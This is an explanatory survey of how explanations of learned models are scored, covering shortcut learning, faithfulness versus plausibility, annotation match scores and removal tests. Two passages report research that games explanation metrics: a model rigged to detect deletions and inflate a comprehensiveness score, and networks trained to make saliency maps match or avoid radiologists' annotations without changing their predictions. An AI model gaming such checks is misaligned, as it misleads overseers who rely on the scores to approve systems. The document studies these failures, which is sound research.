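# Metrics for explanation quality and whether they track understanding of learned models

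## What are explanations of learned models, and what do scores for them try to measure?

A learned model is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Most learned models are neural networks, which pass an input such as a photograph or a sentence through many layers of simple arithmetic units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers in those layers, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs agree with a large set of examples. Nobody decides what any single number is for, so nobody can look up why the network gave a particular answer. The field of explainable AI, also known as interpretability, tries to explain these answers. Its researchers have proposed many kinds of explanation and many scores for telling good explanations from bad ones. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications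 relevant to just the automatic scores and sorted the scores into 41 groups.

### Why accuracy does not show which features a model uses

Engineers usually judge a model by its accuracy on examples held back from training, but this accuracy may not show which rule the model learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, because it had learned the objects' location, not their shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were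 smaller), and no test on similar pictures can distinguish them.

Shape is the intended feature here, meaning the part or property of the input that the designers want the model to base its answer on. Location is a shortcut, or spurious correlation, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't intended. The distinction depends on what the designers want, because nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the proper rule.

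The same thing happens with real photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on animals photographed by fixed cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of images from camera sites it had seen in training and 41% from new sites in the same region. In the same paper, a commercial image tagger recognised a cow on an alpine pasture with near certainty, but its top five labels for a cow at the seaside included "water" and "beach" and left out "cow".

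Larger and newer models still have this problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images to text. In one test, the models had to classify a car as a city type or a country type when the background and a nearby object could suggest the wrong answer. Three of the models scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but their accuracy on the hardest combination of car, background and object ranged from 31.2% to 86.4%. Their ImageNet scores gave no sign of this gap. The car pictures are artificial composites, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

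### The kinds of explanation

Explanations are one way to find out which rule a model has learned. The most common kind is the feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for how important it is. For the film review "The acting is great", an attribution might give most of the weight to "great". For images, researchers draw the numbers as a coloured overlay called a saliency map. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) summarises the best-known methods. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, SHAP computes how much each feature contributed to the output, and Grad-CAM marks the regions of an image that mattered for the prediction.

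Other explanations concern the inside of the network. A description of a neuron states in words what makes one of the network's units active, for example "names of rivers". Researchers write similar descriptions for the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. This is an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. ("Feature" in that phrase means a pattern inside the network and not a part of the input.)

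A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. A proposed circuit might, for example, consist of five components of a language model that together copy a name from the start of a sentence to its end. Work on circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network component by component.

A self-explanation is a model's account, in words, of why it gave an answer. For example, a chatbot that advises a bank to refuse a loan may add that the applicant's income was too low. The same network generates this explanation, which can be fluent and persuasive while leaving out the computation that produced the advice, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out.

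### Plausible, faithful and useful for prediction

Suppose a classifier sorts farm photographs into "cow" and "no cow". Every cow in its training data stood on grass, and the classifier has learned to answer "cow" whenever enough of the picture is grass. The example is invented, so we know its ground truth, which is the correct answer about what the model uses. Suppose two methods each draw a saliency map for a photograph of a cow in a meadow. One map highlights the cow, and the other highlights the grass.

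Plausibility is how convincing or expected an explanation looks to people. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. The map of the cow is plausible but false. Only the map of the grass would lead anyone to fix the classifier, because it is faithful and exposes the defect.

Simulatability is how well someone given the explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. Someone who has studied the grass map will correctly predict "no cow" for a cow on a beach and "cow" for an empty meadow, while someone who trusted the cow map will get both wrong. But the result depends on which pictures the tester picks. If the tester used only pictures of cows in meadows and pictures of empty barns, both people would get every answer right, and the test would not distinguish the true explanation from the false one. A faithful explanation can also have low simulatability.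 A printout of every number in the network leaves nothing out, but nobody could use it to predict the model's outputs.

Authors do not use these words consistently. Many write "fidelity" or "correctness" for faithfulness, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Chen, Subhash and colleagues, 2022) found papers using one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. A reported gain in "faithfulness" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

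### Three sources of a low match score

A common match score for a saliency map measures how much the map overlaps with a person's outline of the cow. *Shared Interest* (2021) uses such comparisons to sort a model's decisions into recurring patterns of agreement and disagreement with human annotators. If the overlap for the farm classifier is poor, the fault may lie with the model, the explanation method or the outline.

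If the model relies on grass, a good explanation should produce a poor match. *ExSum* (2022) makes the general point that correct explanations of some models should get low alignment scores.

The method may be at fault instead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some saliency methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data. They compared such methods to edge detection, which traces outlines in a picture without using any model. This error can also raise the score, because a method that only traces edges may outline the cow and match the annotation well, whatever the classifier was doing.

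Annotations are imperfect too. Beery and colleagues had between three and ten online workers draw boxes around the animals in each image, and the boxes varied in precision from worker to worker. For their detection experiments, they used a lenient rule that required an overlap of only one half. Models can also use features that no annotator could outline. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) linked particular JPEG compression settings to particular object classes in a training set. The stronger the link, the more the models depended on compression traces that people do not notice.

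Dembinsky and colleagues stress that a person looking at an odd saliency map cannot reliably tell whether the model or the explanation is flawed. Ground truth about the model's internal reasoning would show which, but for most models nobody has it. Researchers usually get it by building it into the experiment. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes models trained on pictures with captions printed in them. The researchers varied how often the captions were wrong, so they knew roughly whether a model relied on the picture or the caption. They then showed 50 people saliency maps made from these models with two methods. In one case where the picture mattered more, people concluded from the maps that the caption did. Whenever one method conveyed the more important concept correctly, the other did not.

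### The case for keeping plausibility and faithfulness apart

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two properties and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may then be the worst outcome.

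They argue that people cannot grade faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Human annotations have the same weakness, since they record what the model should have used. On this view, a score for how well an explanation matches those annotations tends to measure plausibility, even if the calculation looks objective.

An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe what the model did.

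Plausibility still has value. *ExSum* argues that, of two equally correct explanations, the one closer to what people expect is easier to understand and may be the better choice. Plausible explanations may also tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and a measure of faithfulness in explanations written by language models, but the sample was small and another language model did the grading. The correlation also doesn't show whether a particular plausible explanation is faithful, which is what the judge has to decide.

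Any explanation short enough to use simplifies the model, so it will always fail on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose, rather than requiring perfect faithfulness. There is still no agreed way to measure the degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, from November 2026, treats faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available tests are based on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

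### From real tasks to automatic proxies

The standard classification of evaluation methods comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. It has three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts the explanation into a real task with the people who do that task. Doctors make diagnoses with its help, or students use a homework-hint system and then sit a test.
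- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or name a change to the input that would produce a different output (counterfactual simulation).
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A formula stands in for quality, for instance a count of how few features the explanation mentions.

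Evaluations lower on this list cost less but give less direct evidence. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, add that results from real use can also mislead. An explanation may raise trust just because it makes an output look justified, without anyone understanding the system better. Asking people whether they understood doesn't solve this problem, since some will have only an illusion of understanding. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, therefore recommend measuring perceived and actual understanding separately. It is harder to say what actual understanding consists of, but correct answers to questions about the model are better evidence of it than a feeling of clarity.

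Doshi-Velez and Kim said that automatic proxies are most appropriate once studies with people have validated the kind of model or explanation in question. The field relies heavily on proxies, but few papers include such studies. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability and found that 128 of them (0.7%) had run a human study. Some of the others presumably never set out to help a human reader, so the share among papers that did must be higher.

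Relying heavily on a proxy is also risky because, under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop measuring what it was chosen for. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets. By then, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), the link between those measures and inflation had mostly broken down.

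Explanation scores can fail in the same way. One such score, comprehensiveness, measures how far a model's confidence falls when the words cited by an explanation are deleted. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) gave a model a routine that detects such deletions and changes the model's confidence only then. On film reviews, this raised the score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for unaltered reviews.

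A score that nobody has gamed may still be a poor guide to what people learn. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict the decisions of a simulated AI from highlighted stretches of a graph. They had built the ground truth, so they could set the correctness of the highlights at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So correctness affected people's predictions, but not proportionally. Most published scores only estimate correctness, which makes them even less direct measures of understanding. The question for each score is whether it rises and falls with people's understanding of the model.

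## How is the match between an explanation and the intended features scored?

For images, a match score compares a saliency map with a region that a person has marked with an outline or a box. Once the annotations exist, a computer can calculate the score for thousands of pictures. Researchers use several formulas, which can give very different results for the same map.

### The formulas

Let G be the set of pixels in the marked region and S the set of pixels that the saliency map picks out as important. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

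IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

The intersection over union (IoU) is 0 when the two regions do not overlap and 1 when they are identical. Suppose a picture is a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The object covers 20 cells, the salient region covers 16, and 12 cells belong to both. Together the regions cover 20 + 16 − 12 = 24 cells, so the IoU is 12/24 = 0.5.

This number alone doesn't show whether the map missed part of the object or extended beyond it, so *Shared Interest* adds two scores. Ground truth coverage is the share of the object that the map covers, |G ∩ S| / |G|, which is 12/20 = 0.6 here. Saliency coverage is the share of the map that lies on the object, |G ∩ S| / |S|, which is 12/16 = 0.75. A map that covered the whole picture would have a ground truth coverage of 1 but a saliency coverage of 0.2.

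Most saliency methods give each pixel a number rather than a yes or no, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off before calculating any of these scores. One common rule is to keep the pixels whose values are more than one standard deviation above the map's average.

Two other scores need no cut-off. The pointing game, which comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), considers only the pixel with the highest attribution. The map scores 1 if that pixel is inside the marked region and 0 if it is outside, and the average over many pictures gives a percentage. The share of attribution mass is the sum of the attribution inside the region divided by the sum over the whole picture:

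mass share = (sum of A over the pixels in G) / (sum of A over all pixels)

where A is the attribution of a pixel. Some papers call this relevance mass accuracy or the energy-based pointing game. In the grid example, suppose each of the 12 overlapping cells has an attribution of 5, each of the 4 salient cells outside the object has 10, and all other cells have 0. The mass share is 60/100 = 0.6, but the pointing game gives 0 because the highest values are outside the object. The same map thus scores 0.5, 0.6 or 0, depending on the formula.

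These scores also need a baseline, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reports that always pointing at the centre of the picture, which ignores the model entirely, succeeds 69.5% of the time on one standard set of photographs (VOC07). The same rule succeeds 27.7% of the time on COCO, where many pictures contain several kinds of object. A pointing score of 70% is therefore about equal to the baseline on VOC07 but far above it on COCO.

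### Sorting a model's decisions

*Shared Interest* combines the coverage scores with whether the model's answer was right, which gives eight patterns of behaviour:

| Match with the annotation | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Context dependent | Context confusion |
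| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

In one "sufficient context" example, a classifier correctly recognised a snowmobile, but the map highlighted the rider's helmet. In a "distractor" example, the classifier labelled a picture of a moped as "church", and the map highlighted a church in the background.

In a trial of the method, a dermatologist spent 30 minutes examining a melanoma classifier with a balanced accuracy of 82%. The groups with low IoU contained many pictures in which the classifier seemed to rely on artefacts or on skin far from the lesion. The artefacts occurred only in pictures of benign lesions, so they predicted the right answer in this dataset but might not in a clinic. The dermatologist was willing to overlook a few such cases, but after seeing how many there were, said "I would discard the model."

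Other mismatches did not worry the dermatologist. Some maps covered both the lesion and the skin around it, and these seemed especially interesting because cancerous cells can lie beyond the lesion's visible edge. Distinguishing a likely defect from a possible discovery required medical knowledge. In a second case study, a machine-learning researcher looked at low-scoring beer reviews and found that some of the annotations were incomplete or wrong. Each case study had one participant and no comparison group, so they show that sorting by match score can expose problems, but not how reliably.

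A mismatch may also arise because the model used a different but equally good clue. In *GLIMPSE* (2025), which compares saliency maps for vision-language models with human attention, a model correctly answered a question about a sports picture. Its map highlighted the surface and lines of the court, while people had looked at the players.

### From single decisions to whole models

*Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) averages the match score over a whole dataset and reports it beside accuracy, as a measure of how often a model is right for the right reasons. It uses both IoU and the pointing game.

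Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits with a small coloured square in the top left corner. In one training set the colour indicated the digit (red for 0, orange for 1 and so on), and in the other the colours were random. They trained one classifier on each set. On test pictures where the colour indicated the digit, the classifier trained on random colours was 98.1% accurate and the other was 99.6% accurate, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the one that had learned the shortcut. When the colours in the test pictures were random, that classifier's accuracy fell to 46.1%.

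The match scores separated the two classifiers without this extra test. The most important pixel was on the digit in 69.9% of cases for the classifier trained on random colours and in 4.8% for the one trained with the shortcut. For the shortcut classifier, it was in the coloured square in 93.7% of cases. The IoU with the digit was low for both, at 0.29 and 0.09 respectively. Since even a classifier that used the digit scored far below a perfect IoU, the shortcut was obvious only when the two were compared.

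In the second experiment, two classifiers sorted photographs of faces into smiling and not smiling. For the biased classifier, the researchers chose training pictures in which black hair went with smiling and blond hair with not smiling, at a ratio of 100 to 1. The other classifier saw equal numbers of every combination. Both were over 90% accurate on test pictures with a milder version of the same bias, but on balanced pictures the biased classifier's accuracy fell to 66.2%. The biased classifier's most important pixel was never on the mouth, while the unbiased classifier's was on the mouth in 26.3% of pictures, a score still low enough to raise doubts about the classifier if seen alone. Bang and colleagues point out that people also recognise a smile from the cheeks and eyes, so annotating only the mouth may have been too narrow.

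They then trained three more classifiers on the balanced pictures and compared the maps with several parts of the face. All three were 92% or 93% accurate:

| Classifier | Top pixel on the mouth | Top pixel on the nose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 0.2% | 54.3% |
| C | 39.0% | 29.8% |

These are large differences between models that had the same design and training data. They also expose a weakness in the earlier result. Classifier B scored almost as low on the mouth as the biased classifier had, although it was trained on balanced pictures. (The mouth annotations in the two experiments came from different sources, so the comparison is rough.) A low score for the mouth therefore does not show whether a classifier uses hair colour or the nose and the area around it.

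### What 195 image classifiers showed

Bang and colleagues also scored 195 classifiers trained on ImageNet, using the dataset's bounding boxes as annotations. They made maps for all 195 with Vanilla Gradients, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the output. They also used Grad-CAM for the 150 classifiers with convolutional layers.

The saliency method had a large effect on IoU scores, which ranged from 0 to 0.2 with Vanilla Gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. The choice between IoU and the pointing game mattered much less for ranking the classifiers, since the two metrics' rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

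Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, partly because of the saliency method. A transformer cuts the picture into square patches before processing it, while a convolutional network slides small filters across it. Because of the patches, Vanilla Gradients often highlights blocky rectangles in a transformer's map, which fit an object badly regardless of where the model gets its information. Bang and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of network directly, so it is a problem to choose an architecture by its match score.

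Match scores often did not track accuracy. Three convolutional networks with accuracies of 81% or 82% had average IoU scores of 0.35, 0.47 and 0.57 with Grad-CAM. In another comparison, a small network with 63% accuracy had an IoU of 0.13, while one with 85% accuracy had 0.07. The small network's maps were less focused, which the researchers think may have raised its score, because ImageNet's boxes tend to be large and a scattered map covers more of a large box.

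Bang and colleagues tested whether ImageNet classifiers with higher match scores learn new categories more easily, as they should if a high score means that a model has learned what objects really look like. They fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal features for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, using one training example per category. They found no correlation between match score and performance. They suggest that match scores may not predict generalisation at all, or that CIFAR-100 is a poor test because its pictures usually contain a single object and little background. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

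### How the choice of annotation and formula changes the result

Reporting a match score requires choosing a kind of annotation, a formula and usually a cut-off. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) varied these choices systematically on two sets of artificial shapes (flat and three-dimensional), brain scans and chest CT scans. They derived four annotations from each object's outline: the full region, its boundary, a box around it and a single point inside it. They compared maps from four saliency methods with these annotations, using several formulas in two versions. The "soft" version uses the full attribution values, while the "hard" version first reduces the map to its strongest pixels, usually the top 10%.

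The choice between soft and hard scores could reverse a comparison between saliency methods. For the brain scans with the full region as the annotation, after the researchers put all the formulas on a common scale, Guided Grad-CAM's soft scores averaged 1.23 standard deviations above the mean, against 0.14 for Grad-CAM. On the hard scores, with the same models, pictures and annotations, Grad-CAM averaged 1.21 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.29.

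The researchers also ranked the four kinds of annotation by how well each saliency method's maps fitted them, once with soft and once with hard scores. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), was 0.67 for the flat shapes, 0.42 for both the brain scans and the three-dimensional shapes, and −0.17 for the chest scans. The last figure is imprecise because it comes from only 50 annotated scans and four saliency methods, but it suggests that results from simple test pictures may not carry over to medical images.

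Changing the cut-off hardly affected the pointing game, because the highest-valued pixel stays above any cut-off. It affected overlap scores moderately and distance-based scores most. Karagoz and colleagues recommend reporting how stable a score is across cut-offs, using more than one formula, and matching the formula to the kind of map, for example by using overlap scores for methods that produce compact regions. Choosing the formula to fit the map is reasonable for studying a single method, but it makes methods harder to compare, since each would be scored with a formula that suits it. They also say that a high match score doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful or useful.

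### Training a model to score well or badly

*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023) responds to a benchmark of chest X-rays. The benchmark's creators had concluded from low scores that the saliency methods were unreliable, but Baniecki and colleagues thought the models might be at fault.

They took a network that recognises lung conditions and continued its training with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

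loss = prediction error + α × average squared difference between map and annotation

The number α sets how much the match counts compared with the predictions. One copy of the network learned to produce Grad-CAM maps that fell inside the radiologists' annotations. Another copy was trained on inverted annotations, which pushed its maps outside the areas the radiologists had marked.

For one condition, an enlargement of the central part of the chest, the original network's map had its highest point inside the annotation in 36% of cases. Training towards the annotation raised this to 93%, and training away from it lowered it to 0%. The two retrained networks predicted the condition equally well, with an AUC of 0.87. (AUC measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) For a second condition, a partial collapse of the lung,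 the original rate of 11% rose to 58% with training towards the annotation and fell to 3% with training away from it, with almost no change in AUC.

Grad-CAM was the saliency method throughout, so the differences must come from the networks. A low match score is therefore not enough to show that a saliency method is bad. But the experiment doesn't show what changed inside the networks. Training may have made them use different parts of the X-ray, or it may have changed their maps while leaving the basis of their predictions mostly unchanged. The second possibility is more worrying for anyone who uses match scores to approve a medical system, because a developer could then get a good score without improving the model's reasoning.

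In a larger test with three architectures and four other saliency methods, the effects were smaller and depended on the combination of architecture and method. With one transformer and SmoothGrad, training towards or away from the annotation changed the mass share by 0.17 on average, and predictive performance was practically identical. For several combinations, the mass share barely changed. Some of these involved a saliency method for which the training worked poorly, so they may be less resistant than they look.

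More recently, *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) used the same flexibility constructively, training vision transformers on records of where people look in pictures. The models' saliency maps came to resemble human attention more closely. A control model trained on the same records, but with each record attached to the wrong picture, improved less, so the training taught the model something about the content of the pictures. The gains were largest on pictures where the human viewers disagreed, which is also where it is least clear what a model should match.

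### Can match scores reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected?

Bang and colleagues argue that their method can reveal a bias without anyone having to guess what it is. A match score requires only an annotation of the intended feature, while an ordinary test for bias requires a hypothesis, such as that hair colour matters, and pictures chosen to check it. But Bang and colleagues had two advantages that an engineer with a single model lacks, since they had planted the shortcuts themselves and had a clean model for comparison.

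Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the engineer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a shortcut to the images of one class, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as dependent on the shortcut if adding it to images from other classes made the model predict the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time. A normal model did so less than 10% of the time.

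They then measured how similar saliency maps were to one another and to an ideal map that marked only the shortcut. On their scale, unrelated pictures score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For hand X-rays that contained the tag, maps from models that relied on it scored 0.65 to 0.81 against the ideal map, depending on the saliency method, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could have confirmed it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

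The maps also gave false positives. When the tag was in the picture, the maps of normal models, which did not use it, still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map of the tag. *Feature salience* (2026), which reports experiments with watermarks and lightness, likewise concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task. A conspicuous object outside the annotation can therefore lower a match score even if the model does not use it.

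For pictures without the tag, the researchers compared the maps of tag-dependent and normal models. For three of the four saliency methods, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. This makes the evidence less clear for their conclusion that the maps would not alert anyone to an unknown shortcut. Still, an engineer would have only one of the two maps, and nothing in it would point to a tag that was not in the picture.

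Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticised these similarity measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In their test, saliency maps made of pure noise scored 0.97 on the measure for detecting a known shortcut, barely below the 1.00 of an ideal map. They proposed training a second network to tell from a saliency map whether a model depends on a shortcut. For each of three shortcuts, they trained 100 dependent and 100 clean models on pictures of simple shapes and held back 30 of each for testing. The second network was right 72% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was right 84% to 90% of the time on pictures from the shortcut's class that did not contain the shortcut.

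So the maps contain information about shortcuts, often in a form that people can't see. But this does not solve the engineer's problem, because the second network learned from many labelled examples of models with the same shortcut, and anyone who can supply those examples already knows what the shortcut is.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw saliency maps, others saw different kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only predictions. Half the participants were warned about possible shortcuts. Among the rest, the median rating for classifiers with a shortcut was 4 in the control group and 3 with any of the explanations, so the explanations made people more doubtful,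 but not enough to reject a defective model. With a warning, the median was still 3 for saliency maps. It fell to 2 only for TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures.

These results narrow Bang and colleagues' claim without refuting it. People in the study looked at individual maps, whereas a match score summarises thousands and doesn't depend on anyone noticing something odd. It can warn of an unsuspected shortcut if the shortcut appears in the test pictures, lies outside the annotated region and shows up in the saliency maps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test sets often contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so the first condition is often met. A shortcut on the object itself fails the second condition, and a blurred background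 fails the third.

Even a justified warning doesn't identify the shortcut, so researchers look for patterns in what the maps highlight. One approach groups similar maps so that a person can inspect each group. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead divides each picture into named parts, such as sky or grass, and adds up the attribution for each part over many pictures. This revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the pictures. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, did something similar for sound and found a classifier that relied on laughter to detect applause. In all these methods, a person still has to judge whether a recurring feature is a shortcut.

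### The right region and the wrong property

Every formula in this section uses only the saliency map and the annotation, so two models that produce the same map for a picture get the same score, even if they compute different things from the highlighted pixels. A map gives each pixel a single number for its importance, which doesn't show whether the pixel mattered for its colour, its texture or its place in an outline.

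Bang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises apples only by their colour, because every apple in its training data was red. Its saliency map could cover the apple exactly, giving an IoU of 1. But if the training data also contained green pears, the classifier might call a green apple a pear. They suggest this kind of shortcut as one possible reason why some ImageNet models had high match scores and low accuracy.

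Something similar happens in real models. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examines classifiers built from image generators. It maps which part of a picture the network connects with each word of a description. For a picture of a carrot and an aubergine with the description "an orange carrot", the map for "carrot" highlighted the carrot. When the description was "a purple carrot", it highlighted the aubergine. The network was matching the colour, but a test using only the first description would have produced a high match score.

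A model can also find the right object but still give the wrong answer. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes a network that answered questions about pictures of simple objects. When asked for the colour of a small red ball, it answered "brown", although its saliency map suggested it had located the ball.

Bang and colleagues avoided this problem in the digit experiment by putting the coloured square in a corner, so that a saliency map could separate it from the digit. If they had coloured the digits instead, a classifier that used only colour would probably have produced maps that highlighted the digit, and it could have received as high a match score as a classifier that had learned the shapes.

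To find out which property a model uses, a tester has to change that property without changing the rest of the object, such as by recolouring the apple green. Tests that remove parts of the input come closer to this than match scores do, because they check how the model responds to a change. But blanking out the whole apple removes both its colour and shape, so the result would be the same whether the model uses colour or shape.

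## Do tests that remove parts of the input show what a model relied on?

Removal tests delete or replace the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important, run the model again, and record how its output changes. Unlike match scores, they don't need a person to mark where the answer should come from. If a saliency map highlights the grass in a cow photograph and removing the grass changes the classifier's answer, the map gets a good score, even if an annotator would have outlined the cow.

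### How the scores work

Suppose a classifier gives the review "Great film, superb acting" a probability of 0.9 of being positive, and an explanation cites the words "great" and "superb". ERASER, a widely used benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, has two scores for such a case:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Here f is the probability of the model's original answer, x is the full text and R is the set of cited words. If the probability is 0.3 for "film, acting" and 0.8 for "great superb", comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. High comprehensiveness suggests that the model needed the cited words, and low sufficiency suggests that those words were almost enough by themselves. (Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.)

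Most attributions rank every feature, so researchers also remove features one at a time, starting with the most important, and plot the probability as a deletion curve. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop:

AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] × sum over k = 0 to L of [f(x) − f(x without its top k features)]

where L is the number of removal steps. Suppose the probability falls to 0.8 without "great" and 0.3 without "superb" as well, then rises to 0.4 without "film" and 0.5 for an empty text. The drops are 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which gives an AOPC of 0.32. An insertion curve starts from an empty text or a blurred picture and restores the most important features first, so a good explanation should make the probability rise quickly.

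Infidelity, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare with the two ERASER scores, uses the attribution's numbers and not only its ranking:

infidelity = average over I of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

where I is a change to the input, φ is the attribution, and φ · I is the drop in output that the attribution predicts. Lower is better. Suppose an attribution gives 0.3 each to "great" and "superb". It predicts a drop of 0.3 for deleting either word and 0.6 for deleting both. If the actual drops are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the squared errors are 0.04, 0.04 and 0, and infidelity is about 0.027. No pair of numbers would fit all three deletions, because either word alone keeps the probability high. Redundant features therefore cause trouble for any explanation that gives each feature one number.

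### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to these scores is that removing words from a review can leave text like "film, acting", which is unlike the ordinary sentences the classifier was trained on. The classifier may change its output because the text is strange, even if it did not rely on the missing words.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested an image classifier with an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks with the same design, trained on pictures that had lost the same share of pixels, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, so much of the original network's drop in accuracy must have occurred because the altered pictures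 were unlike those it was trained on.

Unfamiliar inputs can also make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues created artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative about the answer, and tested a ranking that put the useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were right. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 useless features and started on the informative ones.

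It is also unclear what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two common choices. The marginal approach fills in a value from a reference set regardless of the other features, so it might give a 20-year-old loan applicant 30 years of work experience. The conditional approach uses only values that fit the remaining features, but it requires estimating how the features vary together. The two agree only when the features are independent.

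### Retraining, filling in and training for removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They make a saliency map for every training and test picture, replace the pixels it ranks as most important with the average colour, and train a new network on the altered pictures. The more accuracy falls, the better the saliency method scores. Because the new network was trained on altered pictures, their unfamiliarity no longer explains the fall.

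By this measure, three basic methods (gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two variants that combine maps from many noisy copies of a picture, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages these maps, did worse than a single map.

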